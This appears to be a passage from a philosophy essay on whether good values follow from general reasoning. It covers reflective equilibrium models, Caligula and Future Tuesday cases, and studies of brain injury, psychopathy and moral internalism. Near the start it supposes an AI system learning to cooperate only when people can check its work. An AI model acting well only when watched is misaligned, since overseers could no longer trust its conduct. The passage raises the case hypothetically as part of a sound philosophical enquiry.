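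A language model does not depend on other people as a child does, and this may matter for Railton's conjecture. He expects moral sensitivity to be hard to remove because people need cooperation to become intelligent. A language model can absorb the results of centuries of cooperation without cooperating with anyone, much as a manipulative person benefits from trust that others maintain. The conjecture could therefore be true of people but false of language models. Researchers can test this by changing a trained model's values and measuring its other abilities.

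Railton hopes that AI systems will "grow up socially", as partners who learn by working with people. That would bring their training closer to a child's, but what they learned would depend on what the partnership rewarded. If a system did well by cooperating only when people could check its work, it could learn to cooperate only then.

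## Whether good reasoning leads to good values from any starting point

A system that learned poor values in training might still end up with good ones if reasoning reliably corrected them. The source of its moral inputs would then matter much less. But if the result depends on the starting values, two equally good reasoners could reflect indefinitely and still disagree about whether injuries to drivers matter.

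### Adjusting judgments and principles to each other

The best-known account of how such reasoning works is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics (Beisbart and Brun 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). You begin with judgments you already hold, for instance that a certain punishment would be unjust, and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, you revise one or the other, and you continue until all your judgments and principles fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls let people start from judgments of any generality, so they can include both a broad conviction about fairness and a verdict on a single case.

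Philosophers took a method designed for logic and science and applied it to morality with little change, which favours the view that the reasoning step in moral reflection is general reasoning.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a model that a computer can run. A reasoner in the model has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. Each combination of the two gets a score:

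score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness falls when the reasoner drops or reverses a commitment they started with, but not when they add new ones. Each measure has the form 1 − *x*<sup>2</sup>, where *x* is the shortfall, so a small shortfall lowers the measure very little.

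The reasoner picks the theory that scores best with their present commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and alternates until neither changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that this process always ends, because every change raises the score and there are only finitely many combinations. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, the end point was the best one available 95 percent of the time. Sometimes two end points tie for the best score, and the model selects one at random.

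"Best" here means best by these three measures. They compare the commitments with the theory and with the reasoner's own starting point, but none measures whether that starting point was good.

### Two managers with one method

Suppose Anna and Ben each run a delivery company and are considering the same three measures: shorter shifts that would prevent injuries to drivers, quieter vans that would let residents sleep, and a more expensive supplier whose workers don't fall ill. Each measure would prevent suffering much worse than its cost, but none would save either company money.

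They can choose between two principles. Under the broad one, a company ought to prevent suffering whenever the suffering is worse than the cost of preventing it, which requires all three measures. Under the narrow one, it ought to do so only when this saves it money, which requires none of them.

Anna starts out giving other people's suffering slightly more weight than Ben does. Both think they ought to shorten the shifts but need not change supplier. They disagree only about the vans, which Anna thinks she ought to buy and Ben thinks he need not buy.

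Anna's reasoning here uses the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' own examples, which are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. Five sentences are at issue, one for each measure and one for each principle. A theory gets a penalty of 1 for each commitment it contradicts and 0.3 for each sentence it implies on which she has no view yet. The broad principle contradicts her view of the supplier and implies two new sentences, that it is itself true and that the narrow principle is false. Its account score is 1 − (1.6/5)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.90. The narrow principle contradicts two of her commitments and scores 1 − (2.6/5)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.73. Listing her three judgments as three principles would fit them better, but the loss of systematicity would outweigh the gain, so she adopts the broad principle.

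Now she reconsiders the supplier. If she accepts the broad principle but keeps her old view of the supplier, her total score is 0.986. If she changes that view, she loses a little faithfulness but her commitments match her theory perfectly, and the total is 0.996, so she changes supplier.

Ben's figures are reversed. The narrow principle contradicts only his view about the drivers, so he adopts the principle and gives up that view.

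| | Anna, start | Ben, start | Anna, end | Ben, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten shifts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buy quieter vans | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Change supplier | No | No | Yes | No |
| Principle | None | None | Broad | Narrow |
| Final score | | | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Both have become more coherent and have done equally well by the model's standard. But they agreed about two of the three measures at first and now agree about none, and Ben's reasoning has led him to give up his only humane judgment.

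If faithfulness to their starting views had no weight at all, Anna's first judgments would still lead her to the broad principle and Ben's would still lead him to the narrow one, and both end points would score a perfect 1. Their disagreement therefore does not depend on people holding on to whatever they began with, which some critics say makes reflective equilibrium too conservative.

With a better imagination, Ben might have thought of the principle that a company owes care only to its own staff. That principle fits all three of his starting judgments and would have let him keep his concern for the drivers, but he would still have had no concern for the residents.

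### How often the starting point matters

Larger simulations with the same model give an idea of how typical Anna and Ben are. They used 13,000 randomly generated networks of seven logically linked sentences, with two random starting positions per network. The analysis counted only full equilibria, in which the score is the highest possible and the theory implies exactly what the reasoner accepts.

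Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 77 percent led to only one, but different starting points usually led to different ones. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 pairs (27 percent) reached the same one.

The simulated reasoners moved closer together. Only 7 percent of the starting pairs were compatible, meaning that somebody could accept both positions without contradiction, compared with 31 percent of the final pairs. Some of this increase came from reasoners resolving their own contradictions, because many of the random starting positions contradicted themselves and so were compatible with nothing. About one in six of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible, like Anna and Ben's final views.

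The simulations also tested the old complaint that reflective equilibrium lets people justify anything. They covered every possible starting position in 30 networks, 2,186 in each. Typically, about 870 of these reached a full equilibrium, at one of only about 22 end points. The preference for simple theories probably explains much of this narrowing, since few theories are both simple and far-reaching. Yet in every network, each sentence belonged to at least one end point and its negation belonged to another. Two reasoners could therefore reach opposite conclusions about any claim without either making a mistake by the model's standards.

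These sentences have no content, and the reasoners never talk to each other. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a different model to study when a community would reach a shared equilibrium. They found it "surprisingly difficult" for the community to settle on a small number of equilibria, even though every member was sure to reach one. Real people probably converge more than either model suggests, because their starting points aren't random. Almost everyone dislikes pain and cares about somebody. But that means much of their agreement comes from what they have in common before they start to reason.

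### A coherent Caligula

Hume thought that reason could not rule out any starting preference. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort. In his view, reason can only show people that a preference rests on a false belief or that they have chosen the wrong means to their ends.

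The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave a more disturbing example, a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to make other people suffer, knows all the facts, and has desires that fit together perfectly. More information would not put this Caligula off, because he already knows that torture hurts and likes it for that reason.

Sharon Street accepts what seems to follow, that an ideally coherent Caligula would have good reason to torture people. Street is a Humean constructivist, so she thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from the values that person already has. Walden explains that she denies that any "substantive moral conclusions" follow from the mere fact that somebody makes judgments about what to do. People can still be wrong about their reasons on this view, as Sepielli grants in *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a review of a book of essays on the philosopher Derek Parfit.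 For example, Ben would be wrong about the vans if his other values turned out to require them.

Most people feel sure that Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people. According to a commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013), part of Street's answer is that this feeling is about moral reasons, which may not be the same as a person's reasons overall. We can still call the torture wrong while accepting that Caligula, given what he cares about, has no overall reason to stop. This answer is consistent, but if we accept it, we can no longer hope that Caligula could discover his error by thinking harder.

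Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, argues that anyone who uses practical reason is already committed to the categorical imperative, Kant's basic moral law, and that specific duties follow from it. Roughly, even a cruel emperor like Caligula has to value his own capacity to choose to treat his choices as worth acting on, and consistency then requires him to value the same capacity in his victims. If she is right, no one could be coherent and have Caligula's values. The weak point is the appeal to consistency. Caligula may value his capacity to choose because it is his, just as a parent can value her own child above others without contradicting herself.

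### Indifference to Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example on the other side concerns a man's attitude to his own future. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures as anybody would, except that he doesn't care at all what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that the agony will hurt just as much. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

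His preferences need not contain any contradiction, yet Parfit thinks they are plainly irrational. If that is right, good reasoning requires more than coherence, and a good reasoner might also see that it makes no sense to dismiss pain because it is somebody else's. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said he preferred to start from simple cases rather than from ethics because ordinary reasons for caring about things don't seem mysterious. He argued that anyone who thinks there can't be such reasons should conclude that there can't be reasons for believing things either.

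*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes how Street, in a paper defending the man, distinguished two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight, and he minds the pain once Tuesday comes. His earlier self keeps arranging for his Tuesday self to suffer, so he is in effect working against himself. That is certainly a bad way to live, but a Humean can explain why, since most of what he wants will go better if he stops. In the other version, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he has it. He is then consistent, but so unlike us that our confident verdict about him may come from picturing somebody else. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues for a third reading instead.

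One could also imagine a man who hates the pain on Tuesday as much as anyone would but never counts it as a reason to have chosen differently, even while he is screaming. Parfit's verdict is harder to avoid in this case. But even if we accept it, much more argument is needed to show that ignoring other people's pain is also irrational. The day of the week is an absurd reason to ignore a pain, but whether the pain is mine or yours seems a more serious difference, and many egoists have thought so without seeming confused.

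### What fully rational people would want

Michael Smith defines what is desirable as what we would desire if we were fully informed and rational. He has argued that people in that condition would all converge on the same desires. Moral argument does seem to have produced much agreement over time, for instance that slavery is wrong.

Whether fully rational people would share the same values depends largely on what "rational" includes. If it means being informed and coherent, Anna and Ben could both be rational and still want different things. If it also means giving weight to other people's suffering, fully rational people might well agree, but only because the definition excludes those who wouldn't. The history of slavery does not settle the question, because the people who changed their minds usually already disliked cruelty, as Caligula does not, and had failed to apply that dislike to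 the treatment of slaves.

The case for convergence would be stronger if there were a moral premise that anyone could grasp by reason alone. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought there were several. In Suikkanen's list of them, justice requires treating like cases alike, prudence requires aiming at one's own good over a whole lifetime, and benevolence requires promoting the good of everyone. But prudence and benevolence sometimes require different actions, and Sidgwick never found a satisfactory way to choose between them.

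De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, tried to defend impartial benevolence over egoism using an argument that Street had made against objective ethics. Street argued that evolution shaped our values to favour what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values matched any moral truths independent of our attitudes. De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that this casts doubt on egoism but not on impartial benevolence, because evolution easily explains why people put themselves first, whereas concern for distant strangers would not have helped anybody's genes. They think we know that benevolence is right through a general faculty of reason, which evolved because it was useful and also lets us do mathematics that our ancestors never needed.

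If Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, general reasoning would give moral reflection one of its inputs as well as its method, and any sufficiently good reasoner could find that input, whatever it valued at the start. But Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, points out that they set out to defend one particular ethical judgment. Even if they succeeded, reason might not settle much else.

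Sepielli objects that they say too little about what this faculty is or how it gives access to moral truths. Without such an account, it is hard to see why evolution would have made the faculty reliable about those truths. Crisp (2016) argues that the egoist principle is no more open to evolutionary debunking than the principle of impartial benevolence. He may be right, because evolution plausibly gave people sympathy for those around them, and people may have extended it to strangers as their societies grew. That would explain impartial benevolence without any direct insight into its truth. Crisp returned to the argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2025), where he also considered disagreement among equally well-placed thinkers and argued for a more sceptical position.

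That disagreement also weakens the comparison with mathematics. Mathematicians who dispute a proof can usually settle the matter by finding the faulty line. Philosophers have studied Sidgwick's axioms for well over a century and still disagree about whether prudence or benevolence should take priority when they conflict.

In a defence of this kind, Parfit argued that evolution was apt to give us true moral beliefs, but he used some of those beliefs to show it. Street calls this unacceptable because their reliability is what is in question. The philosopher Richard Chappell answers that we are entitled to rely on all our beliefs, including moral ones, when we assess any of them. Sepielli is not persuaded, because we can explain why our eyes are reliable about tables and chairs, and would be worried if we couldn't. Chappell's answer may be enough for someone who already believes in benevolence,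 but a coherent Caligula could use the same method to vouch for his own values.

### Evidence that everyone shares

People who start from different beliefs can sometimes reason their way to agreement. Suppose one person is 90 percent sure that a coin always lands heads, and another is 90 percent sure that it is fair. Each time the coin lands heads, the odds that it always does double. After ten heads in a row, both people are more than 99 percent sure that it always lands heads. They converge because both count the same tosses as evidence, whatever they believed before.

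Moral reflection can draw on shared evidence too. Anna might take Ben to meet the residents whom the vans keep awake, and he might change his mind. But the visit would work because Ben already has some concern for other people's suffering, which it could strengthen. Caligula, who lacks that concern, would meet the same residents and enjoy their suffering. Unless benevolence is an axiom that any good reasoner can grasp, moral reasoners may share a method and all the facts, become more coherent, and still not arrive at the same values.

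## Whether moral reasoning and intelligence come apart in people

Gibbard's Caligula is imaginary, but some real people seem to reason well while caring little about others. On the general-reasoning view, moral ability should mostly rise and fall with intelligence, whereas on the separate-faculty view, an injury or an unusual childhood could damage moral ability and leave intelligence intact. Psychologists have looked for gaps between the two in gifted teenagers, trained philosophers, patients with brain injuries and prisoners.

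### What a moral reasoning test measures

The Defining Issues Test, which Rest devised in the 1970s, became the dominant measure of moral development. It grew out of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking passes through stages. In his theory, young children think mostly about punishment and reward, older ones also care about approval and keeping order, and some adults come to judge their society's rules by more general principles. In one of the test's six stories, Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Test takers get no points for choosing either option. They read 12 considerations, most of them typical of a particular stage, and rank the four they think most important.

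The best-known score measures how highly someone ranks the principled considerations. Each one earns 4 points in first place, 3 in second, 2 in third and 1 in fourth. Across the six stories, 60 points are available, and the score is the percentage that went to principled considerations. Someone who ranks them first and third in every story gets 36 points, or 60 percent. The lists also include a few meaningless statements that sound impressive, to identify people who choose by vocabulary. *Stages of moral judgment development* analyzed 55,319 cases and found that the order of the stages in people's answers fitted the theory well.

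The Defining Issues Test, which is meant to measure moral reasoning, could be measuring verbal ability instead. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow examined this possibility in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability?* (1995). In two samples, adolescents in the top 0.5 percent for intellectual ability scored higher than peers of average ability and college freshmen four or five years older. Their advantage seemed to come from verbal ability rather than any other psychological variable in the study. Sanders and colleagues could not confirm that the test measures anything distinct from verbal ability, and advised anyone studying moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well.

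Rest's group replied in 1999 that after they controlled for verbal ability, the scores still helped to predict other things, such as people's opinions on public controversies. The two findings are compatible, since verbal ability may explain why gifted teenagers outscored freshmen, while equally articulate people still differ in which considerations they think important.

The link with verbal ability only modestly supports the general-reasoning view, because the test mostly measures the reasoning step, which could rely on general reasoning even if the separate-faculty view is correct.

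A study of younger children used a different kind of test and found no link between moral reasoning and intelligence. In *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016) gave 129 German children aged six to eight a non-verbal intelligence test based on finding patterns in figures, and told them four stories about a child who did something wrong, such as stealing another child's candy. IQ scores ranged from 82 to 145. The correlations between intelligence and giving a moral reason, such as that the victim would be hurt, ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant. Most children gave moral reasons, so the more intelligent ones had little room to do better.

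All of the children said that all four acts were wrong, but when asked how they would feel if they had done the same thing, between 12 and 26 percent, depending on the story, said rather good or very good. Intelligence did not predict whether children expected to feel bad for moral reasons. At that age, children seem to know that an act is wrong before they would feel bad about having done it, and a high IQ does not seem to shorten the delay.

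Many earlier studies found that gifted children were morally advanced, but *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) criticises them for treating giftedness as equivalent to intelligence. Some researchers classified children as gifted because they had places in special programmes, often on a teacher's nomination, without testing their intelligence. The review also describes Narvaez's finding that students of high academic ability tended to score higher on the Defining Issues Test, although ability did not consistently predict their scores. Intelligence may therefore enable sophisticated moral reasoning without guaranteeing it.

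### Whether training in ethics helps

Ethicists have practised moral reasoning more than almost anyone. If skill in reasoning improves moral judgment, irrelevant details should affect their judgments less than other people's. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested this by varying the order in which people read pairs of moral dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports the share of each group who rated flipping the switch and pushing the man as morally equivalent.

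| Group | Read switch case first | Read push case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People's opinions about pushing were fairly stable, but their opinions about the switch case moved towards the answer they had just given about pushing. The order also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. About 62 percent endorsed the principle of double effect if they had read the switch case first, compared with 46 percent if they had read it second.

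Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether reflection would remove the order effect in 497 philosophers and 921 academics from other fields. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. It also affected philosophers who reported expertise on these problems or a stable opinion before the experiment. Among ethics specialists, 26 percent rated the two cases as equivalent when the switch case came first and 56 percent when it came second. The earlier effect on endorsement of principles did not recur, as 59 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order and 62 percent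 after the other.

The wording of a problem mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone. Some participants instead read how many people would die under each programme. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths and 32 percent when it was about lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent.

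In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann later tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Across all five scenarios, framing affected the philosophers slightly less, but the difference between the groups was not significant. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while the philosophers showed no significant effect. But one of the researchers accepted that the laypeople's result would not remain significant after a correction for the number of tests.

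These studies are evidence that more skill in argument does not by itself make moral judgments reliable. But they are poor evidence for a separate moral faculty, because similar errors occur outside ethics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a study in which the framing of the disease problem swayed intelligence analysts more than college students. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not test whether philosophers' judgments are more stable on non-moral puzzles, such as those in logic or the philosophy of mind. If those judgments shift as much, the experiments show a limit of human reasoning in general.

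### When the injury comes in adulthood

Brain injuries can separate abilities much more sharply than training does. A patient known as EVR was a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour when he was 35. The damage included much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region just above the eye sockets. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he could take hours to choose a restaurant, and he lost several jobs, went bankrupt in a reckless business venture and divorced twice.

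In 1991 the neurologists Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They asked him to think of solutions to awkward social situations, predict the consequences of actions and work out the steps towards a social goal. They also gave him moral dilemmas like Kohlberg's. EVR did at least as well as healthy people on every task, and his moral reasoning was on the border of Kohlberg's principled stages, which many adults never reach. After listing plenty of good options in one session, he said he still wouldn't know what to do.

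EVR's case is fairly typical. Boes, Grafft and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, describe adults with this damage as usually normal in language, memory and general intelligence, but self-centred, impulsive, lacking in empathy and poor at making decisions. EVR's failures were not especially moral, because he also had trouble looking after his own interests. He couldn't choose a restaurant or see that a business partner was unreliable.

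Later research found that the damage does change some moral verdicts. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six patients with damage on both sides of the brain. According to Scientific American's *When morality is hard to like*, the researchers compared these patients with people who had injuries elsewhere in the brain and people with no brain injury. The six patients answered most dilemmas much as the others did, but they were more willing to approve of the harm in cases like the footbridge. Like the others, they rejected harm that would serve only a selfish purpose.

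Those verdicts are unusual, but many philosophers would agree with them, so it would be wrong to count them as moral errors. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that these patients also judge actions mostly by their outcomes and neglect what the person meant to do. This is a clearer failing, because it makes a failed attempt to hurt someone seem less serious than it is.

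Koenigs's results fit the theory that emotion normally stops people from approving of the push, but results from the ultimatum game complicate it. In this game, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that the patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. If the damage simply muted their emotions, they should accept a small share more readily, because it is better than nothing. They may react strongly to an insult in front of them but weakly to a harm they only read about.

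### When the injury comes in childhood

EVR had 35 years to learn about right and wrong before his operation. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described a 20-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man who had suffered damage to the same region before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up in stable homes and had normal intelligence. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* reports that they lacked empathy and behaved amorally. Unlike EVR, they also did badly when they only had to talk about moral dilemmas. They reasoned at the earliest of Kohlberg's stages, mainly about how to avoid punishment.

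Boes and colleagues studied a boy, B.W., who was born with a malformation in this region on the left side. His verbal IQ was 94 and his non-verbal IQ 116, both average or higher. From the age of six he stole, lied and attacked people, and when his parents punished him he did the same thing again the next day. At 11, he told hospital staff he was hearing voices and wanted to kill himself, then bargained for a mobile phone and an electric scooter that he said would improve his mood. He later said he had never heard voices or meant to harm himself. After his father restrained him one evening, he waited until the next day and hit his father on the head with a wrench.

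B.W.'s brothers and sisters are a useful comparison because they had the same parents and upbringing. On a questionnaire about psychopathic traits that parents filled in, B.W. scored 32 and his three siblings scored 10 or 11. But he also had epilepsy and took several drugs for it. When surgeons operated years later, they found abnormal cells in his left amygdala, a region important for emotion. So the malformation found earlier may not be the whole cause.

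Early and late injury probably differ in their effects because people need this region to acquire moral understanding, but not to keep it. An adult who loses it still has what he learned before, while a child who never had it may hear the same rules as other children without learning why they matter. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two studies in which earlier damage did less harm to other mental abilities and more harm to social and moral reasoning. Young brains often develop other ways to support language and memory, but they seem to have no good substitute for this region in social and moral reasoning.

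EVR's case suggests that moral reasoning can survive without the capacity that normally turns it into action, but Anderson's patients suggest that people can't learn to reason well about morality without that capacity, even if their intelligence is normal. Together, the cases fit a version of the inputs form of the separate-faculty view in which people need the special input to learn moral reasoning but need it much less afterwards.

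However, the children's deficit may not be specifically moral. Railton's account of moral learning depends on a child adjusting her expectations and values in response to what happens. B.W. did not adjust to punishment, which teaches children practical lessons, such as avoiding hot stoves, as well as moral ones, such as not hitting. *The neurobiology of moral sense* similarly reports that people with early damage can be insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions. A general deficit in learning from bad outcomes would seriously impair moral learning without affecting performance on many of the puzzles in an intelligence test.

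### Psychopaths and moral knowledge

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulation and a lack of guilt. Psychologists have often tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three usually say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that pulling someone's hair would still be wrong.

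In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a task of this kind to 10 psychopaths and 10 other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not reliably separate the two kinds of rule. They tended to say that breaking any rule would be wrong, even with permission. Blair proposed that they lacked empathy, so a victim's pain did not strike them as a special reason against an act. But patients hoping for release might also condemn everything to look reformed.

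In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed the incentive to condemn every act in order to look good. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked which ones. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than those with lower scores. Some individual features of psychopathy did predict performance. So did IQ, which suggests that the task partly measures general reasoning.

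Maaike Cima and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2010 after giving trolley-style dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people. All the groups judged harming someone by physical contact less permissible than harming them at a distance, and the psychopaths' pattern of judgments was much like everyone else's. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

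Total psychopathy scores can hide differences, though. *Rational, emotional, or both* found no meaningful link between offenders' total scores and their moral decisions, but separate parts of the disorder predicted opposite decisions and may have cancelled out. Moral knowledge may not be entirely intact either. In an online study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some people said whether they found an action acceptable and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people with psychopathic traits differ from others partly in their own standards and partly in their understanding of society's.

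In a 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall and colleagues, psychopathy had a correlation of about 0.16 with unusual moral decisions and about 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone with above-average psychopathy has about a 55 percent chance of making more unusual moral decisions than average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. For poorer reasoning, the chance is about 53 percent. These differences are very small for a disorder that psychiatrists associate with serious harm to others.

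Psychopathic traits seem to be more closely linked to what people say they would do than to what they judge acceptable. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered ten moral dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would harm one person to save several, but no more likely to say that doing so was acceptable. These choices were hypothetical, and studies of offenders can't easily show whether real behaviour follows the same pattern. Psychiatrists diagnose psychopathy partly from a history of bad behaviour, so people selected this way would be expected to behave worse than their answers suggest. Researchers also dispute whether they sincerely make the moral judgments they report.

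### What is lost and what is spared

The three groups have different strengths and weaknesses at the steps of moral reflection that researchers have tested.

| | Adult brain injury | Early brain injury | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence test scores | Usually normal | Normal | Vary widely |
| Moral inputs | Mostly spared, but with less weight on intentions | Poorly developed | Mostly spared |
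| Reasoning from them | Spared | Immature | Nearly normal |
| Being moved by the conclusion | Impaired | Impaired | Probably impaired |

The researchers in these studies always supplied the moral question, so none of the studies tested whether people notice one for themselves. The studies also did not test whether people could revise a final goal.

All three groups show a single dissociation, in which intelligence or moral reasoning is less impaired than conduct. Conduct is unlikely to be simply the harder task, since most people of average intelligence keep a job and don't attack their parents, while EVR reasoned better than most people but could not manage his own affairs.

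A double dissociation would also need people who reason and plan badly but whose moral reflection is good. *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* reports that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder usually due to heavy drinking, generally showed less mature moral reasoning than healthy people, so they are not an example. Toddlers help strangers before they can plan much, which suggests that concern for others can come before sophisticated reasoning, but helping someone is not the same as reflecting on one's goals. A better example may be hard to find, because moral reflection needs reasoning even if it also needs something else.

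The nearest thing to a reverse case comes from children with injuries to different parts of the frontal lobes. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* notes that damage to the upper outer part tended to impair executive functions such as planning and self-control, while damage to the lower and middle part did more to disrupt social development. This suggests that planning and social learning depend on partly different mechanisms, but a handful of case reports is not enough to satisfy Shallice's rule.

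A more convincing reversal comes from within moral judgment, where damage to two brain regions has opposite effects. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory and imagining scenes, were less likely than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are more likely to approve. This is evidence that more than one process contributes to moral verdicts. It is weak evidence on whether those processes are separate from general intelligence, since remembering and imagining scenes are useful for almost everything.

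The brain injuries also separate intelligence from moral conduct, but they don't quite match the dispute about AI, because intelligence tests ask set questions with definite answers and don't require anyone to pursue a goal for years. B.W.'s mother rated his lack of planning at 7 and his siblings' between 1 and 5, and EVR's plans for his own life repeatedly failed. Their moral and practical failures occurred together, which is roughly what Müller and Cannon would expect if planning and moral reflection depend on the same abilities. But the ability that failed seems to be whatever makes a distant consequence matter enough to change what someone does now. People need that ability for prudence as well as morality, and it does not look like reasoning.

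The most informative person to study would be someone who plans extremely well over many years and cares about no one else. Researchers have mostly recruited from clinics and prisons, where they are likely to meet people whose plans went wrong. A psychopath who built a successful company and never broke the law would be much less likely to take part in these studies.

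## Whether a moral conclusion moves the one who reaches it

A person who plans brilliantly and cares about no one else may still be able to say correctly that what they are doing is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person really believes it. Motivational internalists hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists hold that the motivation depends on something besides the judgment, usually a desire, so two people could make the same judgment and only one be moved by it. If internalists are right, the logistics system could not sincerely conclude that it ought to shorten the night shifts without having some motive to shorten them. General reasoning might then produce motivation as well as a conclusion, contrary to the motivation form of the separate-faculty view.

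### Versions of internalism

*Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) starts from a simple version of internalism, on which anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. This version is unconditional, meaning that it applies whatever state she is in, but the motivation can be weak. Someone who thinks she ought to visit her uncle in hospital but goes to the beach instead still fits this version if she felt some inclination to visit him. The philosopher J. L. Mackie read Plato as making a much stronger claim, that anyone who saw what was good would pursue it whatever else they wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers all seem to reject this stronger claim.

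Depression is a problem even for the simple version of internalism, because a severely depressed man may judge that he ought to phone his daughter and feel no inclination to do it. Many internalists therefore make the connection between judgment and motivation conditional. Some say it holds only in psychologically normal people, while Michael Smith and Christine Korsgaard say it holds in practically rational people. John McDowell and others say it holds in morally perceptive people, so anyone who is unmoved has failed to see something.

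Other cases involve no illness or irrationality. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who has worked for 20 years to help the sick and poor decides that she has done enough. She loses her motivation to help but still thinks she ought to. Deferred internalism is compatible with this case because her earlier judgments did motivate her. Some versions require only that such judgments motivate other people in her community.

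| View | What follows if someone sincerely judges that they ought to do something |
|---|---|
| Overriding internalism | They have a motive that defeats all others |
| Unconditional internalism | They have some motive, which others may defeat |
| Conditional internalism | They have some motive if they are psychologically normal, practically rational or morally perceptive |
| Deferred internalism | They have some motive, or related judgments of their own or their community's come with one |
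| Externalism | They have a motive only if something else, usually a desire, supplies it |

### What happens when people change their minds

Smith's main argument for internalism starts from changes of mind. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and sometimes protests outside a clinic, until a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. If she is a good and strong-willed person, we would expect her to stop protesting. Smith argues that internalists can explain this easily, because on their view the motive comes with the judgment. Externalists need a separate desire to explain why her motivation follows her judgment, and he thinks only a desire to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, could do this.

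Smith objects that a good person who decides she ought to help a friend wants the friend to be better off, and not merely as a way of doing what is right. He calls caring only about doing right "a fetish or moral vice".

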